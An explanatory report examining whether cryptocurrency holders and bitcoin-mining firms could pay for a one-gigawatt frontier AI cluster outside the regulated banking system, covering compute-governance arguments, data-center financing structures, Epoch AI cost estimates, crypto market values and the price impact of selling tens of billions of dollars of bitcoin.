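# Whether cryptocurrency wealth and bitcoin-mining firms could finance frontier AI compute outside the banking system

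## What it would mean to pay for an AI cluster without banks

A frontier cluster is a set of AI chips in one data center, large enough to train the most capable AI models. In late 2026 that means about one gigawatt of IT power, which is the electricity the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other overhead. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion to build and equip, take around two years to complete, and use about as much electricity as Seattle.

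Even the largest technology companies now borrow part of the money they spend on AI clusters. They borrow from banks, insurers, funds and registered securities markets, all of which must follow financial law and sanctions. A government that wants to stop or slow a project can therefore put pressure on the people who lend to it or move its money.

Cryptocurrency is digital money that its owners can hold and transfer without a bank. Crypto-native capital here means the separate pool of money controlled by cryptocurrency holders and by the companies that issue, trade and lend it. Some companies that produce bitcoin, the oldest cryptocurrency, also own land with large power connections, which AI companies want. Whether these groups could pay for a frontier cluster beyond the reach of financial regulators depends on what happens to the money at each step between the coin's owner and the chip seller.

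### Why large spending is a point of control

The argument for governing AI through its physical inputs goes back to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Anyone can copy an algorithm or a trained model, but computing power ("compute") has four properties that make it easier to govern. Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. Officials can count the chips and measure their performance. Finally, a handful of companies dominate the supply chain.

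That argument rests on chips and power. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton (2025) applied nearly the same list to finance: payments are measurable and detectable, they run through a few large institutions, and those institutions can refuse a customer. Denton was writing about AI programs that spend money on their own, but the reasoning seems to carry over to clusters, since a purchase of tens of billions of dollars is much easier to detect than a program's purchases.

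Researchers agree less about how much weight money deserves. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two include financial intelligence, meaning the use of financial information to spot people acquiring chips. *The AI Race Beyond Chips* (Yu, 2026) gives finance a much more central role. It argues that an export license only permits a company to buy chips, while financing contracts determine whether anyone builds the data center and who controls it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes the related argument that asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds can refuse to supply the money.

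A buyer with enough crypto wealth could avoid a bank's refusal to lend but would still face every control on chips. Regulators would mainly lose early warning. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) points out that developers often have to secure funding in advance and that the chips usually arrive at the end of construction. A loan agreement can therefore exist long before there is a working cluster to find.

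### Coins, stablecoins, exchanges and custody

A coin such as bitcoin is an entry in a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep identical copies of. Nobody promises to redeem it, so it is worth whatever a buyer will pay. Its owner controls it with a secret number, the private key. Anyone who has the key can sign a transfer without a bank's approval.

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed price, usually one dollar. The issuer holds reserves against the tokens, such as short-term US government debt. Stablecoins move over the same kind of ledger as other coins, but one large difference is that the main issuers can freeze particular tokens so that no one can move them.

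Exchanges are companies that let customers trade coins for other coins or for ordinary money. Those that deal in dollars need bank accounts to pay their customers, and in most large markets the law requires them to check customers' identities and screen for sanctions.

Custody means keeping the private keys. An owner can keep them personally or leave them with an exchange or a specialist custodian, which can then block a withdrawal if a court orders it. A regulator can therefore reach some owners through a custodian but would have to find others in person, even if they own the same amount of bitcoin.

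### What a bitcoin mine offers an AI company

A bitcoin miner is a company that runs specialised machines to process bitcoin transactions. The machines guess numbers until one meets a condition set in bitcoin's software. The first miner to find such a number adds the next batch of transactions to the ledger and earns new coins and fees. The chips in these machines can do only this calculation, so a miner that moves into AI keeps its site and replaces the machines.

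A mining site can be worth a lot to an AI developer because it already has a grid connection, which may otherwise take years to get. Power makes up almost all of a mine's running costs, so miners chose industrial land with cheap and plentiful electricity (Smolaks, 2025, *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories*). Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt US data center and found that a one-year delay costs about $550 million over the facility's life, while doubling its electricity price would cost about $441 million. If the cost of delay grows in proportion to size, which is a rough assumption, a one-gigawatt site, ten times as large, loses more than $5 billion for each year it waits.

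Most of the rest has to be new. The Energy Mag's *The ‘Mullet’ Mining Pitch Has a Catch* (2026) cites an industry executive's view that a mine and an AI site have little in common beyond the land, the substation and the transformers that step the voltage down. The two differ most in these respects:

| | Bitcoin mine | AI data center |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uptime | An outage costs the miner the coins it would have earned; most mines have no batteries or generators | Tenants may want close to 99.999%, or about five minutes of outage a year |
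| Cooling | Simple; some machines stand outdoors under a roof | Liquid cooling, because one rack of chips can draw 130 kilowatts or more |
| Networking | A basic internet connection | Very fast links, because thousands of chips must stay in step |

The networking comparison comes from *AI vs Mining*, an explainer by the mining company Bitdeer, and the others come from Smolaks and The Energy Mag. Applied Digital, a mining company in North Dakota, illustrates the gap. It designed new buildings for its AI campus at Ellendale while it continued to run more than 100 megawatts of mining. The design for the first building included two separate utility feeds and 360,000 gallons of chilled water to keep the chips cool through a power cut.

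A miner with a suitable site can offer hosting or an AI cloud. In hosting, also called colocation, the miner rents out powered and cooled space, and a tenant installs its own chips. In an AI cloud, the miner buys the chips and rents out their use. OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their compute by renting it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips and other computing equipment account for the large majority of a data center's cost, so a miner that hosts a frontier cluster pays for only the smaller part of it.

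### The path of the money

Financing an AI cluster involves four steps: obtaining the money, converting it to dollars, paying suppliers, and repaying any debt.

Companies ordinarily pay for AI clusters from their own earnings and, increasingly, with borrowed money. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) reports that the largest US technology companies sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025. These companies also set up separate firms with outside investors, and those firms borrow to build a data center and lease it back to the technology company. Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project* (2025) reports that JPMorgan Chase lent $2.3 billion to build 206 megawatts of capacity at Abilene, with Oracle as the tenant. Morgan Stanley arranged more than $27 billion of debt for Meta's Hyperion campus in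 Louisiana, and ArentFox Schiff's *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development* treats that deal as a template for the industry.

Some of this lending already comes from private credit funds rather than banks. These funds lend investors' money directly, and the BIS expects their role to grow quickly. But borrowing from them does not take a company outside regulated finance, because the funds must also obey sanctions and many of their borrowers have credit lines from banks.

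In a crypto version, the money would come from a holder's coins, an issuer's profits, a miner's earnings or a loan from a crypto-native lender. Such loans exist on a small scale. In August 2026 the crypto exchange company Bullish committed $100 million in stablecoins to USD.AI, a blockchain-based service that lends against AI chips, according to The Defiant's *Bullish Provides USD.AI $100 Million Facility for GPU-Backed Loans*. That is about 0.3% of the cost of Abilene.

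Next, the holder has to convert the crypto into dollars, a step that an ordinary project skips. A holder can sell coins on an exchange or borrow dollars against them. A very large sale pushes the price down as it proceeds, so the seller gets less than the starting price on average. A stablecoin holder with an account at the issuer can redeem the tokens for dollars. Each route normally ends with a bank transfer. Denton expects the points where crypto is converted into ordinary money to remain useful to regulators even if much else moves onto blockchains.

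The developer then has to pay suppliers. Chips are the largest expense, and lenders are starting to finance these too. Pinsent Masons' *AI chip financing* describes a $500 billion arrangement under which private capital firms pay for Nvidia's chips and technology companies lease them. Builders need money throughout construction, and power companies may require financial security before they connect a data center. Under a rule that Texas proposed for large electricity users, a one-gigawatt data center would have to post $50 million, according to a calculation in Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. The law firm Foley & Lardner says the proposal allows cash, a guaranty from a company with an investment-grade credit rating, or a letter of credit from a major US bank. The sum is tiny compared with the cost of the cluster, but a developer with only bitcoin could not post it without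 first getting dollars or finding a guarantor.

The last step is repaying the debt. The borrower is often a project company, a subsidiary that holds one project's assets, contract and debt so that lenders have first claim on them. A bank or private credit fund typically pays for construction, and longer-term debt replaces that loan once the site is running. Investors judge this debt by the tenant's lease, so Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) equates rating the bond with rating the lease. If the tenant looks weak, a stronger company can add a backstop, a promise to cover the payments if the tenant doesn't. Lenders also keep close control of the money until they are repaid. For loans to a developer's parent company, Skadden's *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (2025) lists typical protections such as control over the parent's accounts, claims on spare cash and a veto over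 changes to important contracts. A buyer who pays for everything up front has no debt to repay and needs none of these arrangements.

### Three degrees of independence from banks

People who talk about crypto "funding" a data center can mean any of three degrees of independence from banks, depending on which of the four steps still go through one.

A cluster is *crypto-earned* if its owner made the money in crypto but spends it through banks. It is *crypto-lent* if crypto-native lenders provide the money but suppliers still receive bank dollars. It is *crypto-settled* if every payment, from the first chip order to the last loan installment, is made in coins or stablecoins.

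| Step | Crypto-earned | Crypto-lent | Crypto-settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Sale of coins, or profits from issuing, trading or mining them | Loans from crypto-native lenders | Any crypto-native capital |
| Becoming dollars | Through an exchange or issuer, into a bank account | The lender or the borrower converts stablecoins into bank dollars | Does not happen |
| Paying suppliers | Bank transfer | Bank transfer | Coins or stablecoins |
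| Repaying debt | None, or bank dollars | Usually a tenant's bank dollars, which someone converts back | Coins or stablecoins |

If an owner pays with money earned from crypto and has enough to need no loan, no lender can block the project. Regulators keep every other means of control, because the dollars sit in a bank account before they reach a supplier. Money borrowed from crypto lenders is exposed in much the same way. A bank's credit committee no longer decides whether the project goes ahead, but a bank can still refuse to process the payments.

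Only the crypto-settled degree would take banks out entirely, and it would require the chip seller, the builder and the power company all to accept tokens. They have wages and taxes to pay in ordinary money, so most would presumably sell the tokens soon afterwards and receive the proceeds through a bank. If they took stablecoins, the issuer could still freeze them. If they took bitcoin, they would risk a fall in its price between signing a contract and receiving payment.

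A single project can mix these degrees, so it is safer to classify each payment than the whole project. Some deals involving crypto companies reach none of the three. According to ArentFox Schiff, the bitcoin miner TeraWulf borrowed in the high-yield bond market to build a data center for Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, and Google provided a conditional backstop for Fluidstack's lease. That backstop helped make the bonds attractive to investors.

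## What a frontier cluster costs and how much crypto wealth exists on paper

Without lenders, a buyer has to cover the full price of a cluster, which in late 2026 is about $38 billion for one gigawatt of IT power. All cryptocurrency together had a market value of about $1.7 trillion in early December 2026, about 45 times that price. But that wealth is spread across a very large number of people, and a cluster needs one buyer, or a small group, able to commit tens of billions of dollars.

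### How Epoch AI arrives at a price

Companies rarely publish the cost of a single data center, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to calculate a site's cost by estimating its IT power from satellite images, permits and company statements, and then multiplying that figure by a fixed price per watt.

Researchers can estimate a data center's power use from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips draw turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outside or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. The researchers count the cooling units and their fans, then convert the count to megawatts using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google site in Omaha, they estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, which almost exactly matches a permit document.

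If they know how many chips a site has, they use a more reliable formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The 1.14 multiplier allows for computing equipment other than the AI servers. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceXAI's filing for its stock market listing describes batches of chips at Colossus 2, its Memphis site, that draw about 210, 220 and 400 megawatts. Multiplying the total of 830 megawatts by 1.14 gives 946 megawatts of IT power.

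A frontier cluster costs $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utility works. At that rate, Colossus 2 costs $35.8 billion. The other current figures below come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a running list of changes to its database. Computing power is given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance.

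| Site | Date | IT power (MW) | Cost ($ billion) | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | October 2026 | 1,037 | 39.3 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2 | June 2026 | 946 | 35.8 | 1,112,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | November 2026 | 824 | 31.2 | 1,019,000 |
| Anthropic Lake Mariner | October 2026 | 210 | 8.0 | 293,000 |
| Meta Aiken | November 2026 | 129 | 4.9 | 147,000 |
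| Colossus 2, projected | February 2027 | 1,531 | 58.0 | 1,824,000 |

Abilene reached its full planned power on November 1, so its $31.2 billion is no longer a projection.

Dividing cost by power gives about $38 billion per gigawatt in every row because Epoch AI used that single rate to calculate all six costs from the power estimates. The agreement between rows is therefore not evidence that the rate is correct.

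About 80% of the power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site like Colossus 2, an error of that size could put the cost as low as $26 billion or as high as $50 billion, though the company's own filing makes so large an error unlikely there. The researchers once wrongly estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

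The price per watt is harder to check. Epoch AI applies a single price to every type of chip and every year, although it acknowledges that real costs vary a lot with the hardware and the buyer's negotiated discount. New Carlisle supposedly costs 26% more than Abilene despite having 20% less computing power. If Amazon, which designs some of its own chips, gets them for less than the standard rate, the New Carlisle figure is too high. A newcomer paying with crypto would presumably have less bargaining power than Amazon and might pay more than $38 billion.

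Spending figures from Alphabet, Google's parent company, give some outside support for the split between chips and buildings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes the company as saying that about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking and 35% to data centers. The $38 billion rate implies 68% and 32%. This comparison does not test whether the total is right.

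Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave a higher estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt in November 2025. The difference probably reflects only a change of unit, not a 14% fall in cost over a year, because the 2025 figure is per gigawatt of *server* power, before the 1.14 allowance. Dividing by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion, made up of $26.3 billion for hardware (originally $30 billion) and $12.3 billion for everything else (originally $14 billion).

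According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin as the biggest planned site, which should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. At the same price per watt, it would cost about $86 billion. Someone who needs two or three years to raise $38 billion would get a cluster well behind the frontier.

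A buyer doesn't need all the money on the first day. The equipment running at Colossus 2 was worth $9.1 billion in October 2025, $18.6 billion in April 2026 and $35.8 billion by mid-June. That averages $2.3 billion a month from the start of land clearing in February 2025, but nearly half of the total came into service in the last ten weeks. These dates are when the chips could run, and the owner may have paid for them earlier or may still be paying off a loan.

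### The cost per year

Chips lose their value much faster than buildings do, so a single purchase price hides part of the burden. To get a yearly cost, Epoch AI multiplies the price of each asset by a capital recovery factor. This is the fraction of the price that the owner has to earn back every year in order to recover the whole price, plus a return on the money, by the end of the asset's life. For a life of *n* years and a yearly return of *r*, the standard formula is:

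factor = r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

If investors wanted no return at all, equipment that lasted five years would have a factor of 0.20, or a fifth of its price each year. A required return raises the factor and a longer life lowers it. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for facilities. For one gigawatt:

- Servers and networking: $26 billion × 0.24 = $6.2 billion a year
- Facilities: $12 billion × 0.13 = $1.6 billion a year

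That is $7.8 billion a year before electricity, which adds about $0.6 billion, assuming grid power at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and chips that run at 71% of capacity on average. Epoch AI's own model, which also includes maintenance, staff, taxes and water, comes to $8.5 billion.

The yearly cost depends more on how long today's chips stay useful, which nobody knows, than on the price of power. It would be about $13 billion if IT equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

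A crypto holder who bought the cluster outright would need less than $1 billion a year in cash to run it. The rest of the $8.5 billion is depreciation and the return the money could have earned elsewhere. The holder would still have to replace the chips after some years or accept an ageing cluster.

Renting is cheaper for someone who needs the compute only temporarily. A provider would have to charge more than $4 billion for six months' use of a one-gigawatt cluster just to cover its costs, which is about a tenth of the purchase price. But the cloud company could refuse the customer, and it presumably has its own lenders and regulators to consider.

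### The market value of all cryptocurrency

A cryptocurrency's market value is the last traded price of a coin times the number of coins. The data company CoinGecko put the total for all cryptocurrency at $1.718 trillion at 7 a.m. New York time on December 5, 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*). Prices had just fallen sharply, and the total was nearly $2.7 trillion below its fall 2025 high.

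A day later the total was $1.71 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Gains 11.83% as Crypto Market Value Climbs to $1.71 Trillion* (2026). Bitcoin made up 54.8% of that, or about $940 billion, and ether, the Ethereum network's coin, made up 10.3%, or about $180 billion. Bitcoin had been worth $1.002 trillion on December 4, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin’s Market Value Falls to $1.002 Trillion in No. 19 Global Ranking* (2026).

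These totals are imprecise. EconoTimes also recorded $1.59 trillion for December 5, almost $130 billion less than Berkowitz's figure for the same day. It reported that the total rose only 1% in a day, while bitcoin, which made up more than half of the total, rose almost 12% and the other large coins it listed rose 9% or more. Those changes can't all cover the same 24 hours. Prices were moving fast, and compilers may also include different coins.

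Small coins are the least reliable part of any total of crypto wealth. If someone creates a billion tokens and sells one for a dollar, multiplying price by supply gives the coin a market value of $1 billion. Stablecoin holders can normally spend their tokens at close to face value, but a total that includes both the tokens and the issuer's reserves counts the same money twice.

The bitcoin figure is more reliable because dividing bitcoin's market value by its price gives roughly 20 million coins on both December 4 and December 6, and anyone can check the number of coins on the public ledger.

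### Compared with what technology companies spend

Four companies expect combined capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026: about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta, according to forecasts Fitzgerald collected as of late October. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gives a similar total, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Including a fifth company could bring the total to $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

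Four companies will spend the equivalent of about 43% of the market value of all cryptocurrency in one year, or more than three quarters of that of all bitcoin. At that rate, they spend the price of a one-gigawatt cluster every 19 days. Some of the money goes to things other than AI (Amazon says only that the majority is for its cloud business), so they can build fewer clusters than this rate implies.

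Crypto owners could also spend their wealth only once, while the four companies expect to increase their spending again in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion that year, more than the combined value of all bitcoin at the December 6 price. Alphabet alone had nearly that much, $924 billion, in future purchase commitments at the end of September.

These companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for investments, was $62 billion over the last twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. It was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter.

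Crypto wealth couldn't match the AI industry's spending on compute for long, but a single frontier cluster would cost only about 2% of the market value of all cryptocurrency, or 4% of bitcoin's.

### What a holding of a given size would buy

The table below converts several sums of money into the IT power they could finance. The middle columns show the results for a buyer who pays for everything and for a hosting company, which pays only the $12 billion per gigawatt for the site. The last column uses the December 6 price of $46,506 per bitcoin and generously assumes that the holder could sell every coin at that price.

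| Sum | IT power, chips included | IT power, site only | Bitcoin needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | 2.6 MW | 8 MW | 2,150 |
| $1 billion | 26 MW | 83 MW | 21,500 |
| $5 billion | 130 MW | 420 MW | 107,500 |
| $38 billion | 1,000 MW | 3,200 MW | 817,000 |

A buyer with $5 billion could have a data center similar to Meta's site at Aiken, which has the equivalent of 147,000 H100s. That is more than any site had in September 2024, when the largest had about 100,000 by Epoch AI's count, but it is 13% of what Colossus 2 has today. A billionaire with that much to spend could therefore own a serious AI data center without outside money, though not one large enough to train the most capable models of late 2026.

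Bitcoin futures traded at roughly $97,000 in early 2026, according to ABC News' *Cryptocurrencies tumble as Bitcoin falls below $52,000* (2026). At that price, about 392,000 coins would have covered the cost of a gigawatt, less than half as many as in December.

### Who can decide to spend the coins

Market value includes coins under very different kinds of control, and the ledger lists addresses, not owners' names. One person may use thousands of addresses, and an exchange may keep many customers' coins at a few. Analysts try to work out which addresses are controlled by the same party and compare the result with company disclosures, so estimates are much more reliable for listed companies and funds than for private individuals.

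Some coins cannot be spent because the owner lost the private key or died without passing it on. The ledger records when a coin last moved but not whether anyone can still move it, so any estimate of lost coins depends on how many years without movement the analyst counts as loss. Every million lost coins reduces the spendable total by $46.5 billion, which is more than the price of a frontier cluster.

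The threat that quantum computers pose to bitcoin's cryptography may lead to better evidence of which coins are lost. If owners eventually have to move their coins to a safer kind of address, the coins that stay behind will probably be the lost ones. Alex Saunders, a Citi analyst quoted by ABC News, lists dormant coins among the issues that bitcoin has yet to resolve as it faces this threat.

Exchange-traded funds hold bitcoin for investors who would rather own shares in a brokerage account than manage a private key. The company that runs a fund can't use the coins to buy chips, because it holds them for shareholders under published terms that limit the fund to tracking bitcoin's price. A separate custodian normally keeps the keys. Investors can get their money out by selling shares, and on December 3, 2026 they withdrew a net $715.6 million from US bitcoin funds, according to EconoTimes.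 But that sum combines many people's separate decisions, and each investor receives dollars through a broker, so anyone who used the proceeds to buy chips would already be within the regulated financial system.

An exchange's holdings are easier to mistake for its own wealth, because it does hold the keys to its customers' coins. In early December EconoTimes carried a report that Binance, a large exchange, had moved 37,927 bitcoin while reorganising its reserves. At the December 6 price they were worth about $1.8 billion, enough for a data center of 46 megawatts. But an exchange owes its customers the coins they deposit, and they can ask for them back at any time. If it spent those coins on a data center, it couldn't meet withdrawals. FTX, an exchange that collapsed in 2022, had used its customers' money in roughly this way, and its founder went to prison for fraud. An exchange can properly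 spend only its own profit and the coins it owns outright.

Some crypto companies offer accounts that pay interest and let the company lend out the customer's coins. If the company goes bankrupt, the account's terms may decide whether the customer still owns particular coins or only has a claim on the company. While the company is in business, it has to return the coins either way.

Strategy comes closer to being a single buyer. It is a listed US company that has raised money from investors to buy bitcoin, and Berkowitz calls it one of the largest holders. Its managers could in principle sell coins and build a data center, but they would have to justify this to creditors and to shareholders who bought the stock as a bet on bitcoin. The timing would also be poor, as futures tracking its shares were down 17% early on December 5. Because its shares trade on a registered market, a sale this large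 would become public almost at once.

Governments also own bitcoin, mostly because police and courts have seized it from criminals. Laws and court orders determine what happens to these coins, and some may have to go back to victims. A government that wants a cluster can pay for it with taxes or ordinary borrowing and has no need to hide from its own financial regulators.

The remaining holders are private individuals, who are free to spend what they own but about whom outsiders know least. The person who created bitcoin under the name Satoshi Nakamoto may have the largest holding. Analysts infer its size from patterns in the earliest mining records, and nobody has shown that the owner is alive or still has the keys. The best-known fortunes of living people often consist largely of shares in exchanges and stablecoin issuers. The value of those shares is an estimate of what a private company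 might sell for. To buy chips with that wealth, the owner would have to find an investor to buy the shares, probably with money from a bank account.

Eight people with $5 billion each could together just about pay for a gigawatt, if they could sell at the quoted prices and all were willing to put in almost everything.

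## How much cryptocurrency could be turned into dollars

Nobody could sell tens of billions of dollars of bitcoin at the quoted price, because that price comes from the latest trade, which may have involved a small fraction of one coin. In a calm market, a patient seller with $36 billion of bitcoin, about what Colossus 2 cost, could probably still get most of its quoted value. But the sale would take a month or more, and in that time unrelated events could easily lower the price by more than the sale itself would.

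### Order books and market depth

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of open offers to buy (bids) and sell (asks). Someone who wants to sell immediately takes the highest bid first and then works down the list. Suppose buyers want 10 coins at $45,000, 20 at $44,900 and 30 at $44,700. A trader who sells 40 coins uses up the first two bids and part of the third, receiving $44,875 per coin on average, 0.3% less than the starting price. The best remaining bid is $44,700, 0.7% below the starting price. This fall in price during the sale is called the price impact.

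Market depth is the total value of orders close to the current price, usually within 1%. Basis Desk's *Talos* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report by the trading platform Talos, puts bitcoin's depth on major exchanges at $72 million on November 9, 2026. Depth was then about a third below normal, though it soon recovered much of the difference. A $36 billion sale would be 500 times the $72 million depth.

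Even $72 million may overstate what was available to a seller. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Market Depth Falls Nearly 38%* (2026) uses a similar measure that adds bids and asks together, and if Talos does the same, only about half of the total was money waiting to buy. EconoTimes' *Binance Spot Bitcoin Order Book Shows $1.24 Million Bid Surplus* (2026) reports about $7.4 million in bids on Binance's order book on December 6, when bitcoin was at $44,381.

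Talos also found that bitcoin's average price move was 0.30% when order-book depth was below $84 million and 0.18% when it was above $105 million. Thin order books probably cause some of the difference, but traders also withdraw their orders when they expect a big move.

Order-book depth matters most to someone who needs to sell quickly. Trading volume is the better guide for a sale that lasts weeks, because far more changes hands in a day than is on display at any moment. New bids arrive all day, and large buyers often avoid displaying their full orders.

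### The square-root law

Large traders split an order into many small trades, and researchers call the whole series a metaorder. Across many markets, they have found that the average price impact of a metaorder roughly follows this formula:

relative price change ≈ Y · σ · √(Q / V)

- Q is the total amount the trader sells.
- V is the amount that everyone in the market trades in a day, in the same unit as Q.
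- σ (sigma) is the daily volatility, the typical size of a one-day price change in percent (technically, its standard deviation).
- Y is a constant, usually close to 1, that researchers estimate from past trades.

Because of the square root, selling four times as much only doubles the impact.

Donier and Bonart (2014), in *A million metaorder analysis of market impact on the Bitcoin*, tested the formula on about 13 million trades. These were all the bitcoin-dollar trades on Mt. Gox, then the dominant exchange, between August 2011 and November 2013. The data, from an anonymous source, identified each trader by a number, so Donier and Bonart could group each trader's trades into metaorders. A metaorder began when a trader became active after about an hour's pause, and ended when the trader paused again or switched between buying and selling. This gave more than a million metaorders, 61% of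 which were single trades.

Impact grew with the square root of order size over the fitted range, in which the largest orders were about 10,000 times the smallest. Y averaged about 0.9, close to its value for stocks and futures. The estimate varied from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.35, but it held up even during a major crash in April 2013.

Mt. Gox was a primitive market whose 0.6% fee kept out most of the professional firms that profit from small price differences, but the formula worked about as well there as on modern stock exchanges. That makes it more plausible that the formula also applies to today's bitcoin market, which such firms have since entered.

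The price usually recovers somewhat after a metaorder ends. Donier and Bonart found that the price impact faded almost completely for the roughly 3% of orders placed when other traders' buying and selling were about balanced. The recovery doesn't help a seller who has already sold, but it suggests that selling slowly may get better prices than selling quickly.

### How much of the reported trading is real

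To use the formula, a seller needs to know V, but exchanges have a reason to exaggerate it. Websites rank exchanges by volume, and a higher rank attracts customers who pay fees. An exchange can inflate its volume by wash trading, in which the same party buys and sells to itself.

Cong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Crypto Wash Trading*, looked for statistical signs of wash trading on 29 exchanges from July to November 2019. In real trading data, the first digits of trade sizes tend to follow Benford's law, in which 1 is the most common. People also favor round numbers, and very large trades become rarer at a predictable rate as their size increases. Exchanges with a New York license passed these tests. Unlicensed exchanges with a lot of web traffic failed more than 20% of them, and those with less traffic failed more than 60%.

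To estimate fake volume, the researchers measured the ratio of unrounded to round trades on the licensed exchanges and treated unrounded trades above that ratio elsewhere as fake. By this measure, wash trades made up 77.5% of volume on the average unlicensed exchange. The method could misclassify some honest automated trading as fake, although the licensed exchanges also had automated traders.

The figure is seven years old. More bitcoin trading now takes place on regulated exchanges and through funds, so the fake share is probably lower, but it is hard to tell by how much. If exchanges reported $40 billion of bitcoin trading a day and 77.5% of it were fake, genuine volume would be $9 billion. A seller who believed the reported volume and limited sales to a cautious 10% of it would sell $4 billion a day, or 44% of genuine volume. Donier and Bonart note that traders on ordinary financial markets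 rarely exceed 20–30% of volume.

### Selling $36 billion

Suppose that genuine volume is $10 billion a day and that daily volatility is 3%, a fairly ordinary level for bitcoin. Both are assumptions. A seller who stays within 10% of volume can sell $1 billion a day and needs 36 days, since crypto markets don't close at weekends. The formula gives:

0.9 × 3% × √(36 / 10) = 5.1%

That is the fall by the end of the sale. Earlier coins fetch more, and under a square-root pattern the average loss is two thirds of the final one, or 3.4%. The seller would give up about $1.2 billion. The result depends on the assumptions as follows:

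| Genuine daily volume | Days needed | Final impact at 3% volatility | Final impact at 6% volatility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 billion | 72 | 7.2% | 14.5% |
| $10 billion | 36 | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| $20 billion | 18 | 3.6% | 7.2% |

These loss figures look surprisingly small for a sale of about 774,000 coins, almost 4% of all bitcoin, and there are good reasons to doubt them.

The sale is far outside the range of the data. Donier and Bonart separated small orders from large ones at 200 bitcoin in one comparison, and short orders from long ones at 100 seconds. Even large orders on Mt. Gox moved the price by at most one or two times the usual gap between the best bid and the best ask, which was about 0.6%. So the formula has a good record on bitcoin for price impacts of around 1%, but much less of a record for impacts of 5% or more.

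The pattern also broke down in the Mt. Gox data when one-sided buying or selling lasted too long, and impact then grew in proportion to size instead of its square root. By the formula, selling $1 billion in one day lowers the price by 0.85%. If none of that impact faded before the next day's sale, 36 such days would lower the price by 27%. The average coin would sell for 14% less than the starting price, so the seller would receive about $31 billion instead of $36 billion. The actual loss is probably between the results of the two calculations, because some of each day's impact should fade.

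The formula doesn't include the speed of the sale, so it wrongly gives the same 5.1% for a seller who sells everything in four days. Donier and Bonart found unusually high impact when one trader accounted for nearly all the volume.

Other traders' reactions are harder to estimate. Orders on Mt. Gox were anonymous, and the market responded to the total flow of orders, not to any one trader. If people learned that someone had another $30 billion to sell, many would try to sell first, and some buyers would wait for a lower price. The seller would have difficulty keeping the plan secret for 36 days because anyone can see large old holdings move on the public ledger.

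Finally, prices move a lot even without a large sale. If daily volatility is 3% and each day's move is independent, the typical change over 36 days is 3% × √36, or 18%, more than three times the impact that the formula gives. The change could be a gain or a loss, but a seller who has to pay for a construction contract must be prepared for a loss.

### What happened when large holders sold

Nobody is publicly known to have sold $36 billion of bitcoin in a month, but a few smaller sales can be compared with the formula. The estimates below again assume $10 billion of daily volume and 3% volatility.

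| Sale | Amount | Impact by the formula | What the price did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German state of Saxony, June 19 to July 12, 2024 | 49,858 bitcoin, about $2.9 billion | 1.5% | Fell about 18% at its lowest; still down about 11% at the end |
| A client of Galaxy Digital, July 2025 | More than 80,000 bitcoin, more than $9 billion | 2.6% | Fell about 3%, then recovered within days |
| Investors in US bitcoin funds, November 2026 | More than $3.6 billion | At least 1.6% | Fell 23% over the month |

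Saxony's prosecutors had seized the coins in a film piracy case and sold them early, as German law allows for property that may quickly lose value. Traders could follow the transfers on the ledger, and the price dropped by much more than the formula would give. But in early July the trustee of the bankrupt Mt. Gox also began returning coins to former customers, whom many people expected to sell. An 11% fall over 23 days is also within bitcoin's normal range. The case is consistent with the view that a visible seller gets a lower price, but doesn't prove it.

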